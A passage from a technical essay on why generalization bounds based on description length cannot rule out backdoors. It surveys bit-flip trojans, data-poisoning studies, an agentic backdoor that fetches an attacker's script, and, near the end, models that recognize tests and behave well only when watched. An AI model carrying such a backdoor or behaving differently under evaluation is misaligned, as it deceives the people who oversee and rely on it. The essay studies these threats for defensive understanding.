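For language models the change is smaller still. Take a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, and give its backdoor a generous 1,000 bits. The leading term in the bound from Finzi and colleagues is C ln V, the description length in nats per training token times the loss of random guessing. The backdoor adds

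(1,000 × ln 2 / 20,000,000,000) × ln 50,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token

The smoothing term adds less than 10⁻⁷ more. The gap between training loss and guaranteed loss is around 1.8 nats in the typical case, so the backdoor accounts for about one part in four million of it. A backdoor would need around 27 million bits, or more than 3 megabytes, to move the leading term by even 0.01 nats.

Ordinary engineering choices change the bound far more. Storing the same model at 4 bits per parameter instead of 3 adds a billion bits, a million times as many as the backdoor adds. An auditor who saw a slightly longer description than expected would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

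Extra bits matter much more when the description is very short and there are few samples. Lamb and colleagues' most compact adaptor for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has about 80 bits, and their smallest benchmark has 792 examples. By the square-root formula, another 100 bits would raise the margin above the empirical risk from about 19 percentage points to 28. On their largest benchmark, with 300,567 examples, the margin would rise only from 1.0 points to 1.5. The increase on the small benchmark would be easy to see, but it wouldn't identify a backdoor, because a clean 180-bit adaptor would have the same margin.

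### Codes that charge nothing

So far the backdoor has added at least a few bits, but it can add none under two of the codes that researchers use for real language models.

The first is the code behind Finzi and colleagues' main results, which uses the same number of bits for every parameter. The complexity C therefore depends on the number of parameters but not on their values. A model with a billion parameters at 3 bits each takes 3 billion bits whether it is clean, backdoored or untrained. Adding a backdoor by changing the parameters, without changing the format, makes k zero. The remaining terms in the bound depend on the model's losses on the training text, so they change only if the backdoor changes those losses.

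The bound is still true, because a fixed-length code gives every setting of the parameters the same prior probability, and the theorem then holds for all settings at once, including those with backdoors.

In the second case, the certificate treats the base model as given. In Lamb and colleagues' certificates, the existing safety judge is part of the *decoder*, the fixed procedure that turns a string of bits back into a working model. Only the adaptor and its settings count towards the length, so a backdoor among the judge's original parameters adds no bits.

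This is legitimate for the same reason. The original judge was fixed before anyone drew the certification sample, so it can't have been fitted to that sample by luck. Description length enters the bound as a correction for searching through many models. A backdoor that was there before the search began therefore needs no correction, however many bits it would take to describe from scratch.

### Changing one stored bit

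*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing a single stored bit can be enough to backdoor an image classifier with full-precision parameters. The experiments used four standard image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and GTSRB, the last of which contains traffic signs. Li's slides for the paper list three convolutional networks and a vision transformer among the models. On average, 99.6% of images with the trigger got the attacker's chosen label, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%.

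*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025) reports similar results for quantized classifiers, whose parameters take fewer than the usual 32 bits and so might seem to leave less room for such a change. The average success rate was 98.9%, and the average loss of accuracy was 0.0%.

Suppose a classifier has 25 million parameters of 32 bits each, or 800 million stored bits. A 30-bit number can identify any one of them, since 2^30 is a little over a billion. The backdoored classifier can then be described as "take the clean classifier and flip the bit with this number", which adds about 30 bits plus a short fixed instruction to the clean classifier's description. Those 30 bits cover both the trigger test and the response, because the altered network carries out both. A classifier twice as large would need 31 bits.

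CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a plain list of 800 million bits gives a vacuous bound. The backdoor adds no bits to this list, since the classifiers with and without it both take 800 million. If a much better code brought the bound down to a useful level, 30 extra bits would raise the error-free version of the bound by only 0.04 percentage points.

*FlipVLA* (2026) extends this kind of attack to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It changes a limited number of stored bits, and an object in the scene acts as the trigger. Across two models and four sets of tasks, the backdoor worked in 90% to 100% of trials, and success on ordinary tasks fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Describing several changes takes more bits than describing one, but not many more. In a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, it takes 37 bits to identify which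 bit was changed, so even a hundred changes could be described in 3,700 bits.

### When nobody finds the short description

All these calculations give upper limits on the length of the shortest description, which nobody can compute in general. A practical certificate uses the length an actual code produces. That length may be much greater, and the difference could matter in two ways.

A compressor may miss the backdoor's short description. Given only the backdoored parameters, it has no clean model to compare them with, so it can't detect that they differ from one by a single bit. If the backdoor came from training, many parameters will have changed slightly, and a standard compressor may use so many bits to encode these changes that the measured k could be in the millions.

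That would still make little difference to a large language model's bound. The longest adaptor in Lamb and colleagues' tests took 28 million bits. If a backdoor alone needed that many, it would add about 0.01 nats to the leading term for the billion-parameter model above. An auditor would also need to know how long the description would have been without the backdoor, and would normally have no otherwise identical, backdoor-free model to measure.

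The bound could rule out backdoors only if every backdoored model had a long description. A single backdoored model with a short description breaks this condition, whether or not a particular compressor would have found that description. The if-then construction produces such a model from every clean model, and the single-bit experiments provide examples in real networks under a fixed-length code.

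The other possibility is that a restricted form of model cannot represent an exception, and there is evidence that sharp exceptions are harder for such models. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune a model by adding an update to each large table of parameters. The *rank* limits how complicated each update can be. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When LoRA Betrays* that low-rank updates favour smooth changes that affect many inputs and have trouble with abrupt changes that affect only a few. In their example, an image generator has to draw a car when asked for "a car" but a cat when asked for "a cool car".

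Such a backdoor worked only about 5% of the time in ordinary adaptors trained on data that contained it. A method designed to plant the backdoor raised the success rate to 99.8%. On the smaller of the two image generators, the successful adaptor had 28 million parameters, compared with 11 million for a harmless one. This backdoor was therefore large when measured in parameters, although the count is again only an upper limit on what it needed.

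*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) also found that low rank helps against backdoors. As the rank rose from 4 to 512, performance on clean data stayed stable but resistance to backdoors fell. But low rank also made models more vulnerable to poisoned data meant to damage their overall performance.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how the rank of a LoRA adapter affected a backdoor in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's task was to recognize *prompt injections*, inputs that try to override a system's instructions. The backdoor made it label an injection as harmless whenever a particular citation came first. With 25 poisoned training examples, the backdoor worked 52.8% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was between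 95% and 97% at every rank. The tighter limit on the adapter thus weakened the backdoor without hurting the task, as someone hoping to remove backdoors through compression would want.

But the rank-8 adaptor still has about 9 million adjustable numbers, far more than a hundred-bit exception needs. It probably failed because training on 25 examples didn't find a backdoor, not because one wouldn't fit. The result is useful if the threat is poisoned data, but it offers no assurance against someone who edits the parameters directly.

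An 80-bit adaptor is a more serious candidate because it may have no setting that adds a backdoor to a clean base model. However, the results with 13 numbers show that tiny adaptors can switch on a good deal of existing behaviour. Someone would have to study what the adaptor's possible settings do to establish that none adds a backdoor. Its length alone isn't enough, since a valid code can assign its short strings to backdoored models.

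Lelle's experiments also show that training may not produce the exact trigger an attacker intended. The poisoned examples cited one section of one RFC, a numbered document about internet standards. After training, references to any RFC triggered the backdoor 96% of the time on average, while similar citations of other standards triggered it only 17% of the time. In a model from the Llama family, almost any opening that began with the word "per" triggered it. These broader triggers are more likely than the intended one to appear in ordinary inputs.

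## How rare must a behaviour be for the data to miss it?

A backdoor hardly changes a model's description length, so it affects a bound only through the errors it causes, which depend on how often the trigger appears. A trigger in every third request could push the refund model's error rate far above its certified limit of 6.93%, while a trigger in one request in a trillion would add almost no errors.

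### The error budget

Let r₀ be the model's error rate on inputs without the trigger and r₁ its error rate on inputs with it. Then

population risk = (1 − p) · r₀ + p · r₁

Since r₁ can't exceed 1, a backdoor adds at most p to the error rate of its clean twin, and less if the triggered answer is sometimes right. For example, if half the customers who write "as agreed in Lisbon" deserve a refund, automatic approval adds only p/2.

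If the population risk is at most B, a trigger that always causes an error therefore can't have a probability above B. Any probability up to B is consistent with the bound, provided the model makes few enough other errors.

The budget limits only misbehaviour that the loss measures. Suppose the refund model also wrote the replies to customers, and sometimes copied another customer's card number into them. A loss that compares only the model's "approve" or "refuse" decision with the shop's policy would stay at zero even if this happened in every reply.

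The refund model's budget of 6.93% allows a trigger that appears in one request in 15 and causes an error every time. In the worked example for language models, the training loss is 2 nats per token, the guaranteed loss is 3.8, and smoothing caps the loss on any one token at about 13. A backdoor that raised the loss from 2 nats to 13 on every token it affected could therefore affect about one token in six without exceeding the guaranteed loss. With the tightest certified gap so far, 0.26 nats, the same calculation gives about one token in 42.

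For simple triggers, the data justify a much smaller budget than this. A trigger in one request in 15 would appear in about 67,000 of the million sampled requests, but the model answered all million correctly. The bound is so loose because it allows for every possible use of the model's 100,000 bits, including storing the right answers to some of the sampled requests. A backdoor that follows a simple rule doesn't store answers this way, so if it always causes an error, none of the sampled requests contained its trigger.

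We can turn this into a limit by applying the Occam argument to the trigger instead of the model. Let |t| be the number of bits that describe the trigger test t, in a code fixed before anyone sees the data, and give each test an allowance of δ·2^(−|t|). The same steps as before show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trigger that appears in none of the n samples satisfies

p ≤ (|t| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

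For a phrase that takes 24 bits to describe, with a million samples and δ = 0.05, p is at most about 20 in a million, or one request in 51,000. This bound is about 3,500 times stricter than the original budget. It applies only if the backdoor always causes an error and the model makes no errors on the samples, and it still does not rule out triggers rarer than one request in 51,000.

### When every sample misses the trigger

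If a random request contains the trigger with probability p, then n independent requests all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If p = 1/n, the trigger appears once on average, but the chance that it never appears is about 37%. For a million requests, the chances that the trigger never appears are as follows.

| The trigger appears in one request in | Average number of samples with the trigger | Chance that no sample has it |
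|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 333,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

If "as agreed in Lisbon" appears in one request in 100,000, a million samples will almost certainly include it. But an attacker can easily pick a rarer trigger, such as a string of 20 random letters, which takes 94 bits to describe and would practically never appear by accident.

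When no sample contains the trigger, the clean model and its backdoored twin give the same answer to every sampled request. Their empirical risks are therefore equal, and their bounds differ only because the backdoor takes extra bits to describe. For a 100-bit backdoor, the difference is 0.007 percentage points. No other statistic computed from the answers can separate the two models.

Even when some samples contain the trigger, its effect on the average may be too small to notice. A model with an error rate of 2% makes about 20,000 errors on a million requests, and chance typically moves this number up or down by about 140. Ten extra errors on Lisbon letters would raise the empirical risk by only 0.001 percentage points. Someone reading the 20,000 errors might notice that ten of them share an odd phrase, but the bound uses only the total number of errors.

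### The limit for a model fixed in advance

Better compression would tighten the refund model's bound a great deal, since nearly all of the 6.93% comes from the 100,000 bits of description. To see how far this can go, take the best possible case, in which the shop settles on one model before it collects any test requests. There is no search to correct for, so the description length drops out of the bound. If the model then makes no errors on n tests, its population risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

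ln(1/δ) / n

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 1,500 patients has a bad reaction to a drug, the true rate is probably below one in 500.

If a million tests find no errors, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in a million. If people then use the model a billion times a day, on inputs from the same distribution, it could fail up to about 3,000 times a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion tests without an error.

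The 3/n limit comes from the data, so a better proof won't remove it. Suppose a certificate gave 95% confidence, after n error-free tests, that a model's failure rate was below 1/n. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1/n passes all n tests about 37% of the time, and the certificate would be false each time. Its true confidence for that model would be about 63%. The same tests could support a stronger conclusion if there were already good reason to believe backdoors are unlikely, but that reason would have to come from other evidence, such as an inspection of the model's internals.

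Compression can therefore lower the refund model's limit from 6.93% to about 0.0003%, a factor of 23,000. Only more samples can lower it further. A backdoor whose trigger appears in one input in a billion would still be far below that limit.

### Poisoned training data

In all these cases, the trigger was either absent from the samples or caused errors on them. Neither has to be true if an attacker can add text to the training data. The poisoned examples pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen response, and that response is scored as correct, so learning the backdoor reduces the training loss.

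Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models saw about 20 tokens per parameter. The rest, all of the two smaller sizes, saw about 10 or 40. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers trained three models for each combination of these settings, 72 in total.

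Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger string and then gibberish made of 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appears and write gibberish afterwards. Souly and colleagues had the trained models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high for text that is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

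With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The attack worked on the largest model even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on how much clean text lay between them. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. It needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate of 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Ordinary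 tests did not reveal the backdoor, since a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on seven standard benchmarks.

### What the poisoned documents save

Description lengths offer a way to see why the amount of clean text might matter so little. Suppose we want to send someone the training data in as few bits as possible. We first send a model, which takes |h| bits, and then send the data in a code based on the model's predictions, so that text the model expects takes few bits. A backdoor adds k bits to the first part. If it saves s bits on each of N poisoned documents, the shortest total description includes the backdoor as soon as

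N · s > k

The saving s can't include most of the gibberish, because random tokens are unpredictable. With a vocabulary of about 200,000, each one takes about 17.6 bits even with the best model. But the backdoored model can predict when the gibberish will begin. A cautious estimate assumes that the clean model identifies gibberish at once and predicts the rest just as well, so the backdoor saves bits only at the start. If the clean model gave gibberish a chance of one in a thousand at that point, the backdoor saves about 10 bits per document. If the chance was one in a million, it saves about 20.

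With 250 documents, the backdoor therefore saves between 2,500 and 5,000 bits. Encoding it in the model should take far fewer. The trigger is a short string, and the clean model needs no new skill to produce gibberish, so 100 bits may be enough and 1,000 is generous. If the backdoor takes 100 bits, it saves as many bits as it adds after 5 to 10 documents. If it takes 1,000, that happens after 50 to 100. If the clean model also used just one extra bit on every random token, the saving from 250 documents would be more than 160,000 bits.

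This calculation doesn't depend on the amount of clean text, because clean text takes the same number of bits to encode with or without the backdoor, as long as the trigger doesn't also occur in ordinary documents. That fits the experiments, where the number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant. But the calculation doesn't predict the number itself, because training isn't a search for the shortest description. It implies that 100 poisoned documents should have been enough, but 100 were too few in the experiments.

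The savings can also give a backdoored model a slightly better guarantee than a clean one. In Finzi and colleagues' theorem, a bit of description length raises the bound about 13 times as much as a bit of training loss, mainly because the complexity is multiplied by the loss of random guessing. A backdoor that takes 100 bits to describe must therefore save about 1,300 bits of training loss to improve the bound, and it saves more than that on 250 documents, even by the cautious estimate. If the code uses the same number of bits for every setting of the parameters, the backdoor adds no description length, so any saving improves the bound. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the improvement is around a hundred-millionth of a nat per token.

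Theory had already suggested that the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the training data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, studied learners that pick any rule from a given class that fits all the training examples. They defined the *memorization capacity* of a learning problem as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a rule can label in any way while still agreeing with the true rule on almost everything the data source produces. Under their assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if this capacity is at least one for the available triggers.

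For example, suppose all real data lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, and the learner separates two classes with a plane. Tilting the plane about the line where it crosses the sheet doesn't change the answer for any point on the sheet, but changes it for some points above and below. An attacker can therefore trigger a backdoor by moving a point off the sheet. If the data instead fill the whole region around the origin, and the plane must pass through the origin, any tilt causes errors on real data, so the capacity is zero and no backdoor is possible.

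Manoj and Blum proved that, in a model with spare capacity of this kind, the attack succeeds once the number of poisoned examples passes a threshold, however many clean examples there are. But the threshold grows with the complexity of the class of rules, so their result doesn't explain why 250 documents were enough for models of such different sizes. Their result also includes the extreme case of the error budget. The backdoored rule agrees with the true one with probability 1 on clean data, so p is zero and no number of clean samples can expose the backdoor.

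### Behaviours that take more poison

Gibberish and a change of language are easy responses, and both experiments measured them soon after the poisoning. Further training also weakened the backdoors. Souly and colleagues brought the success rate in the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30% by training it on 100 German questions with English answers, and similar training brought the Pythia model's rate almost to zero.

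Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour and followed the poisoning with a full course of clean training. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each model to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the model download and run a script from the attacker's server. They counted an attack as a success if the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same task.

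With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs. With 2,500 among 100 billion tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4% of tasks that contained a rare trigger string. When poison made up 0.1% of the training data, the rate rose to 10.5% for the rare string and 92.7% for a file path containing a particular company's name, a kind of path that is rare on the web but common on that company's machines.

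So 250 documents are not always enough. The number of bits can't explain the difference, since a 40-character web address takes at most 320 bits to spell out, and a model that has learned it saves most of those bits each time it recurs. A better explanation is the content of the documents. In the more successful version of the attack, they state in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command. A model can predict such sentences well without ever producing the command when it sees the trigger. The saving in bits comes from predicting the sentences, and whether the model also acts on them depends on how training generalizes.

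The backdoor was still hard to detect with benchmarks or ordinary prompts. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. After the later training, no poisoned model produced the command on any of 300 ordinary test prompts, but by the rule of three, that result only limits the rate on such prompts to about 1%.

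The effect of some poison does depend on its share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short answers written by another model that had instructions to love a particular subject, such as Catholicism. The fine-tuned models picked up the preference even though all visible references to the subject had been filtered out. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which has the same 40% share of poison.

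This is probably because the preference had no trigger. Clean and poisoned examples answered the same kinds of prompts, so each clean example counteracted the poisoned ones. When a backdoor has a rare trigger, clean examples don't show what the model should do when the trigger appears, so adding more of them doesn't help.

### Poisoned sources and planted examples

Whether a bound still holds for poisoned data depends on how the data was poisoned. Suppose a corrupt clerk in the shop's refund department always approves letters that contain "as agreed in Lisbon", and the shop uses the clerk's past decisions as its known answers. Each new letter reaches the clerk in the same way as the old ones, so the samples are still i.i.d. and the bound still holds. But it now limits how often the model disagrees with the clerk. A model with the backdoor agrees with the clerk on the Lisbon letters and a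 clean model doesn't, so the backdoor counts as correct behaviour.

For a web-scale dataset, the equivalent is a source that regularly produces some poisoned documents. If a fraction ε of its output is poison, each document comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the distribution of clean documents and Q that of poisoned ones. A bound of B on the population risk under the mixture also limits the risk on clean documents, to B/(1 − ε). When ε is one in a million, the two limits are practically the same, so the certificate still says nearly as much as before about ordinary inputs.

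Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, use this mixture to study how poison affects a model's loss on clean text. They prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with ε near the best clean model, the extra loss generally grows with ε squared, so a tenth of the poison adds a hundredth of the extra loss. In their training runs, the loss followed a different power of ε, which they trace to rare but influential examples in the data. They used random corruption at higher rates than a backdoor needs, so we can't tell from their results how much 250 poisoned documents would raise the loss. Clean loss is also a poor test for backdoors, because attackers design them to leave it unchanged.

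If the corrupt clerk were instead a forger who broke into the archive once and replaced 250 of the million letters with forgeries, the archive would no longer be an i.i.d. sample of what the model will face, because the next customer's letter wouldn't come from the forger. The proof would fail at the step where it multiplies the probabilities for separate letters.

A small correction repairs it. The million original letters were i.i.d., and each swap can change the number of errors by at most one. If the forger replaced m of n letters, then with probability at least 1 − δ

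population risk ≤ empirical risk on the altered letters + m/n + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

For 250 forgeries in a million letters, m/n is 0.025 percentage points. The correction works whichever letters the forger chose, because the original bound covers all models at once, including any that training on forgeries might produce. However, the population risk here is measured on honest customers' letters, hardly any of which contain the trigger.

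Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, prove a related result for image classifiers. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker adds a faint pattern to some training images of one class, such as cats, and leaves their labels correct. The trained network should then call any image with the pattern a cat. Yu and colleagues note that the usual bounds don't apply because the poisoned images break the i.i.d. condition. They get around this by finding a part of the training set that is still i.i.d. and applying a standard bound to it. If the attacker alters a fraction α of the images in the target class, the error rate on clean images is, with high probability, at most

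(4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × error rate on the poisoned training set

plus a term that depends on the size of the network and shrinks with the square root of the number of images. The multiplier is about 4 when α is small and 6 when α is one half. This is weaker than adding m/n if the attacker alters only a few images and the network still makes some errors. It is stronger if the attacker alters many images and the network fits them all perfectly, since any multiple of zero is still zero.

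Yu and colleagues also prove a bound for images that contain the pattern. In general, errors on the training set don't determine how the network classifies these images, because the training set shows the pattern only on cats. The bound also requires that the pattern would mislead a clean network, looks much the same on every image, and is simple enough for a network to use as a shortcut. Under these conditions, a small loss on the poisoned training set implies that the network will probably classify a ship with the pattern as a cat. The bound limits how often the backdoor fails, so it is a guarantee for the attacker.

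A pattern designed to approximately meet these conditions was added to 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10. Across three network designs, the trained networks gave the attacker's label to between 90% and 93% of images with the pattern, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by only one or two percentage points. So the same good fit to the training data supports both a guarantee that the network is accurate on clean images and a guarantee that its backdoor works.

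## Why does the guarantee end when the inputs change?

All the bounds so far apply to inputs from P, the distribution that supplied the samples. A backdoor does most of its harm under a different distribution, Q, where the trigger is common. If a bound on risk under P also bounded risk under Q, it would matter much less that the trigger is rare in the samples.

### The step that uses the distribution

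The first step in the proof of the Occam bound connects risk to data. If a model's population risk is above ε, it gets each sampled request right with probability below 1 − ε, because the sampled requests come from the same distribution as future ones. The later steps only divide the probability of failure among the models.

The first step of the proof fails if we replace the population risk with the risk under Q. A backdoored model can be wrong on every request from Q and right on every request from P. It is then certain to have a perfect record on a million samples from P, so no threshold ε can make the probability of that record small, and more samples from P don't help. The theorem bounds only the risk under P because its proof links risk to evidence only through samples from P.

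The token-level bounds on language models are narrower still, since they don't cover new contexts even from P.

### The largest ratio

There is a standard repair for cases where P and Q overlap. The risk under Q is the sum, over all possible inputs x, of Q(x) times the loss on x. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x) gives

risk under Q = Σ (Q(x)/P(x)) · P(x) · loss(x) ≤ W · risk under P

where W is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x), the most that any input's probability has grown. The repair assumes that the right answer to each request stays the same. If the shop changes its refund policy, a model can start making errors without any change in the requests.

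This works reasonably well for mild changes. Suppose requests about gifts make up 10% of the shop's letters for most of the year and 30% in January, and the letters are otherwise the same. Then W is 3, and the refund model's limit rises from 6.93% to 20.8%. The model's risk would reach that limit only if all its errors were on requests about gifts.

Now let Q consist only of requests that contain the trigger, in the same proportions as they have under P. Each one is 1/p times as probable as before, so W = 1/p. If p is one in a million, the limit is

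0.0693 × 1,000,000 = 69,300

or about 6.9 million percent. No cleverer argument from the risk under P alone can reduce the factor of 1/p. If a backdoored model errs on every input with the trigger and on no others, its risk is exactly p under P and exactly 1 under Q.

Better compression alone doesn't make the limit useful. In the best case, where the shop fixes the model in advance and sees no errors in a million tests, the risk under P is at most about 3 in a million, and multiplying by a million still gives a limit of 300%. To show that the error rate on requests with this trigger is at most 1%, the shop would need about 300 million error-free tests, of which 300 would contain the trigger on average. Testing 300 triggered requests directly would give the same 1% limit, but the shop would have to know the trigger.

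### Discrepancy and joint error

The ratio can be enormous even when Q differs from P in ways that would not affect any model's predictions. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) look for a measure of difference that is unaffected by such changes. Their example is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by someone new, whose email has a different distribution.

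A model's error under a new input distribution Q is at most its error under the original distribution P, plus a distance between the two distributions, plus a term for any change in the correct answers. The distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. If an attacker sends one request in 1,000, each containing a rare trigger, the distance is about 0.002, and the refund model's error limit rises only from 6.93% to 7.13%. That limit applies to the average over all requests, so the attacker may still succeed every time. If all the requests contain the trigger, the distance is almost 2 and the limit is above 200%.

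Ben-David and colleagues object that this distance can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it covers sets of inputs that have nothing to do with the models in question. Their main theorem therefore considers a particular class of models. For any two models in the class, it compares how often they disagree under P with how often they disagree under Q. The largest difference over all pairs is the *discrepancy*, and for every model in the class

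risk under Q ≤ risk under P + discrepancy + joint error

The *joint error* is the smallest sum of risks under P and Q that any single model in the class can achieve. If it's large, no model in the class does well on both distributions, so we can't expect training on P to produce one.

The proof compares the trained model with the best joint model. The trained model's risk under Q is at most the joint model's risk under Q plus the rate at which the two models disagree under Q. That disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate under P plus the discrepancy. Their disagreement rate under P is at most the sum of their error rates under P. Combining these bounds gives the theorem.

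How useful this is depends on the class of models. If every refund model in the class uses only the item's price and whether the customer attached a receipt, the phrase "as agreed in Lisbon" can't affect any model's output. The discrepancy is then zero as long as letters with the phrase have the usual mix of prices and receipts, however rare the phrase was under P.

The result is different if the class contains trigger functions. It can then include a clean model and a twin that reverses the clean model's answer whenever the phrase appears. The two disagree with probability p under P and with probability 1 when every request contains the phrase. The discrepancy is therefore at least 1 − p, and adding the refund model's 6.93% takes the limit past 100%. The joint error may still be zero, since the clean model can be right about every letter in both distributions. The theorem gives no useful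 guarantee even though the class contains a good model, because it also contains a bad one that rarely disagrees with it under P.

Limiting the class to short descriptions doesn't remove the twin, which takes only about a hundred bits more than the clean model.

The discrepancy is useful partly because it can be estimated without knowing any right answers. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate distances of this kind by training a classifier to tell inputs from P and inputs from Q apart. The easier they are to tell apart, the greater the distance. But this requires a sample from Q, which a shop that has never heard of the Lisbon phrase doesn't have. If it had one, it could read the letters instead of estimating the distance.

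### Impossibility results

A better learning method might seem able to do what these inequalities can't. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that there are limits to this too. They consider any method that sees labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and they examine three assumptions:

- The inputs from P and Q have similar distributions.
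- Some model in the class has low error on both.
- Each input has the same distribution of right answers under P and Q, a condition called *covariate shift*.

If either the first or the second assumption fails, the other two aren't enough to guarantee success. A backdoor can satisfy the second and third, because the shop's policy doesn't change and the clean model follows it everywhere. The first assumption, similarity, fails because the trigger is rare in one distribution and common in the other.

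No method can get around this. For example, one shop might treat the phrase "as agreed in Lisbon" as meaningless, while another made an agreement in Lisbon and owes a refund to everyone who mentions it. If no labelled letter contains the phrase, both shops can supply the same labelled letters and the same unlabelled letters from Q. A method given only these letters cannot distinguish the shops, so for at least one shop it will be wrong about some letters containing the phrase.

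A common remedy is to *reweight* the labelled examples, giving more weight to those that are more typical of Q. Ben David and colleagues prove that this can't be trusted, because some pairs of tasks are indistinguishable from the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other. Another popular method is to train a network to form internal features that look the same for both distributions while keeping the error under P low. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple counterexample in which these two conditions aren't enough for low error under Q.

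Stronger assumptions make learning possible, but it can take a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the required number of samples grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. For written text, that set is enormous. They also find settings where most of the samples can be unlabelled inputs from Q, which are often easy to collect. This helps a shop that has many new letters it hasn't had time to label, but it doesn't help with a phrase that nobody has sent yet.

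### Ordinary change and deliberate search

Inputs may change simply because the customers change. In the January gifts example, the ratio is small and the repaired bound is still informative. But ordinary change can also make a trigger much more common by accident. If the shop opens a branch in Lisbon, the trigger phrase might go from one letter in 100,000 to one in 100. A backdoor that always causes an error would then make 1% of all answers wrong instead of 0.001%. The old certificate would not show this increase, although at that rate someone would probably notice the complaints.

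A person who knows the trigger can put it in every request they send, and its probability under P doesn't affect whether it works. They may also need only one success, in which case the average risk over all traffic is the wrong thing to limit.

Including attacks in the samples helps only against similar attacks. An operator has to recompute the safety-judge certificates from Lamb and colleagues when the inputs change, but can't do so for an attack that nobody has reported.

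### Models that recognize tests

A shift in the inputs can also trigger misbehaviour without an attacker. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, that difference can itself act as the trigger, and the model might behave well on inputs it classifies as tests and badly on all others. The trigger would be rare in the test distribution but present in almost every real input, so testers would rarely see misbehaviour that is common in real use.

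How much this weakens a guarantee depends on how reliably the model recognizes tests. Suppose it recognizes 96% of them and misbehaves in the other 4%. A hundred independent tests would then catch it with a probability of about 98%. If the tests it fails to recognize otherwise resemble real use, the ratio W is at most 25. In that case, 3,000 tests without a failure would bound the failure rate at 0.1% in tests and 2.5% in deployment. But if the model failed to recognize only one test in a million, W would be a million and the tests would establish almost nothing about deployment.

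There is good evidence that current models can recognize tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, ran a set of scenarios designed to reveal sabotage of safety research. It found no sabotage, but it also found that models could, when prompted, reliably distinguish its tests from harmless deployment data. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

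This 96% measures how often the model raised the question, not how often it reached the right answer, and it is a different figure from the 96% in the calculation above. A model that raises the question in every test may also raise it constantly in real use. The figure also doesn't show what the model would have done if the question had never occurred to it.

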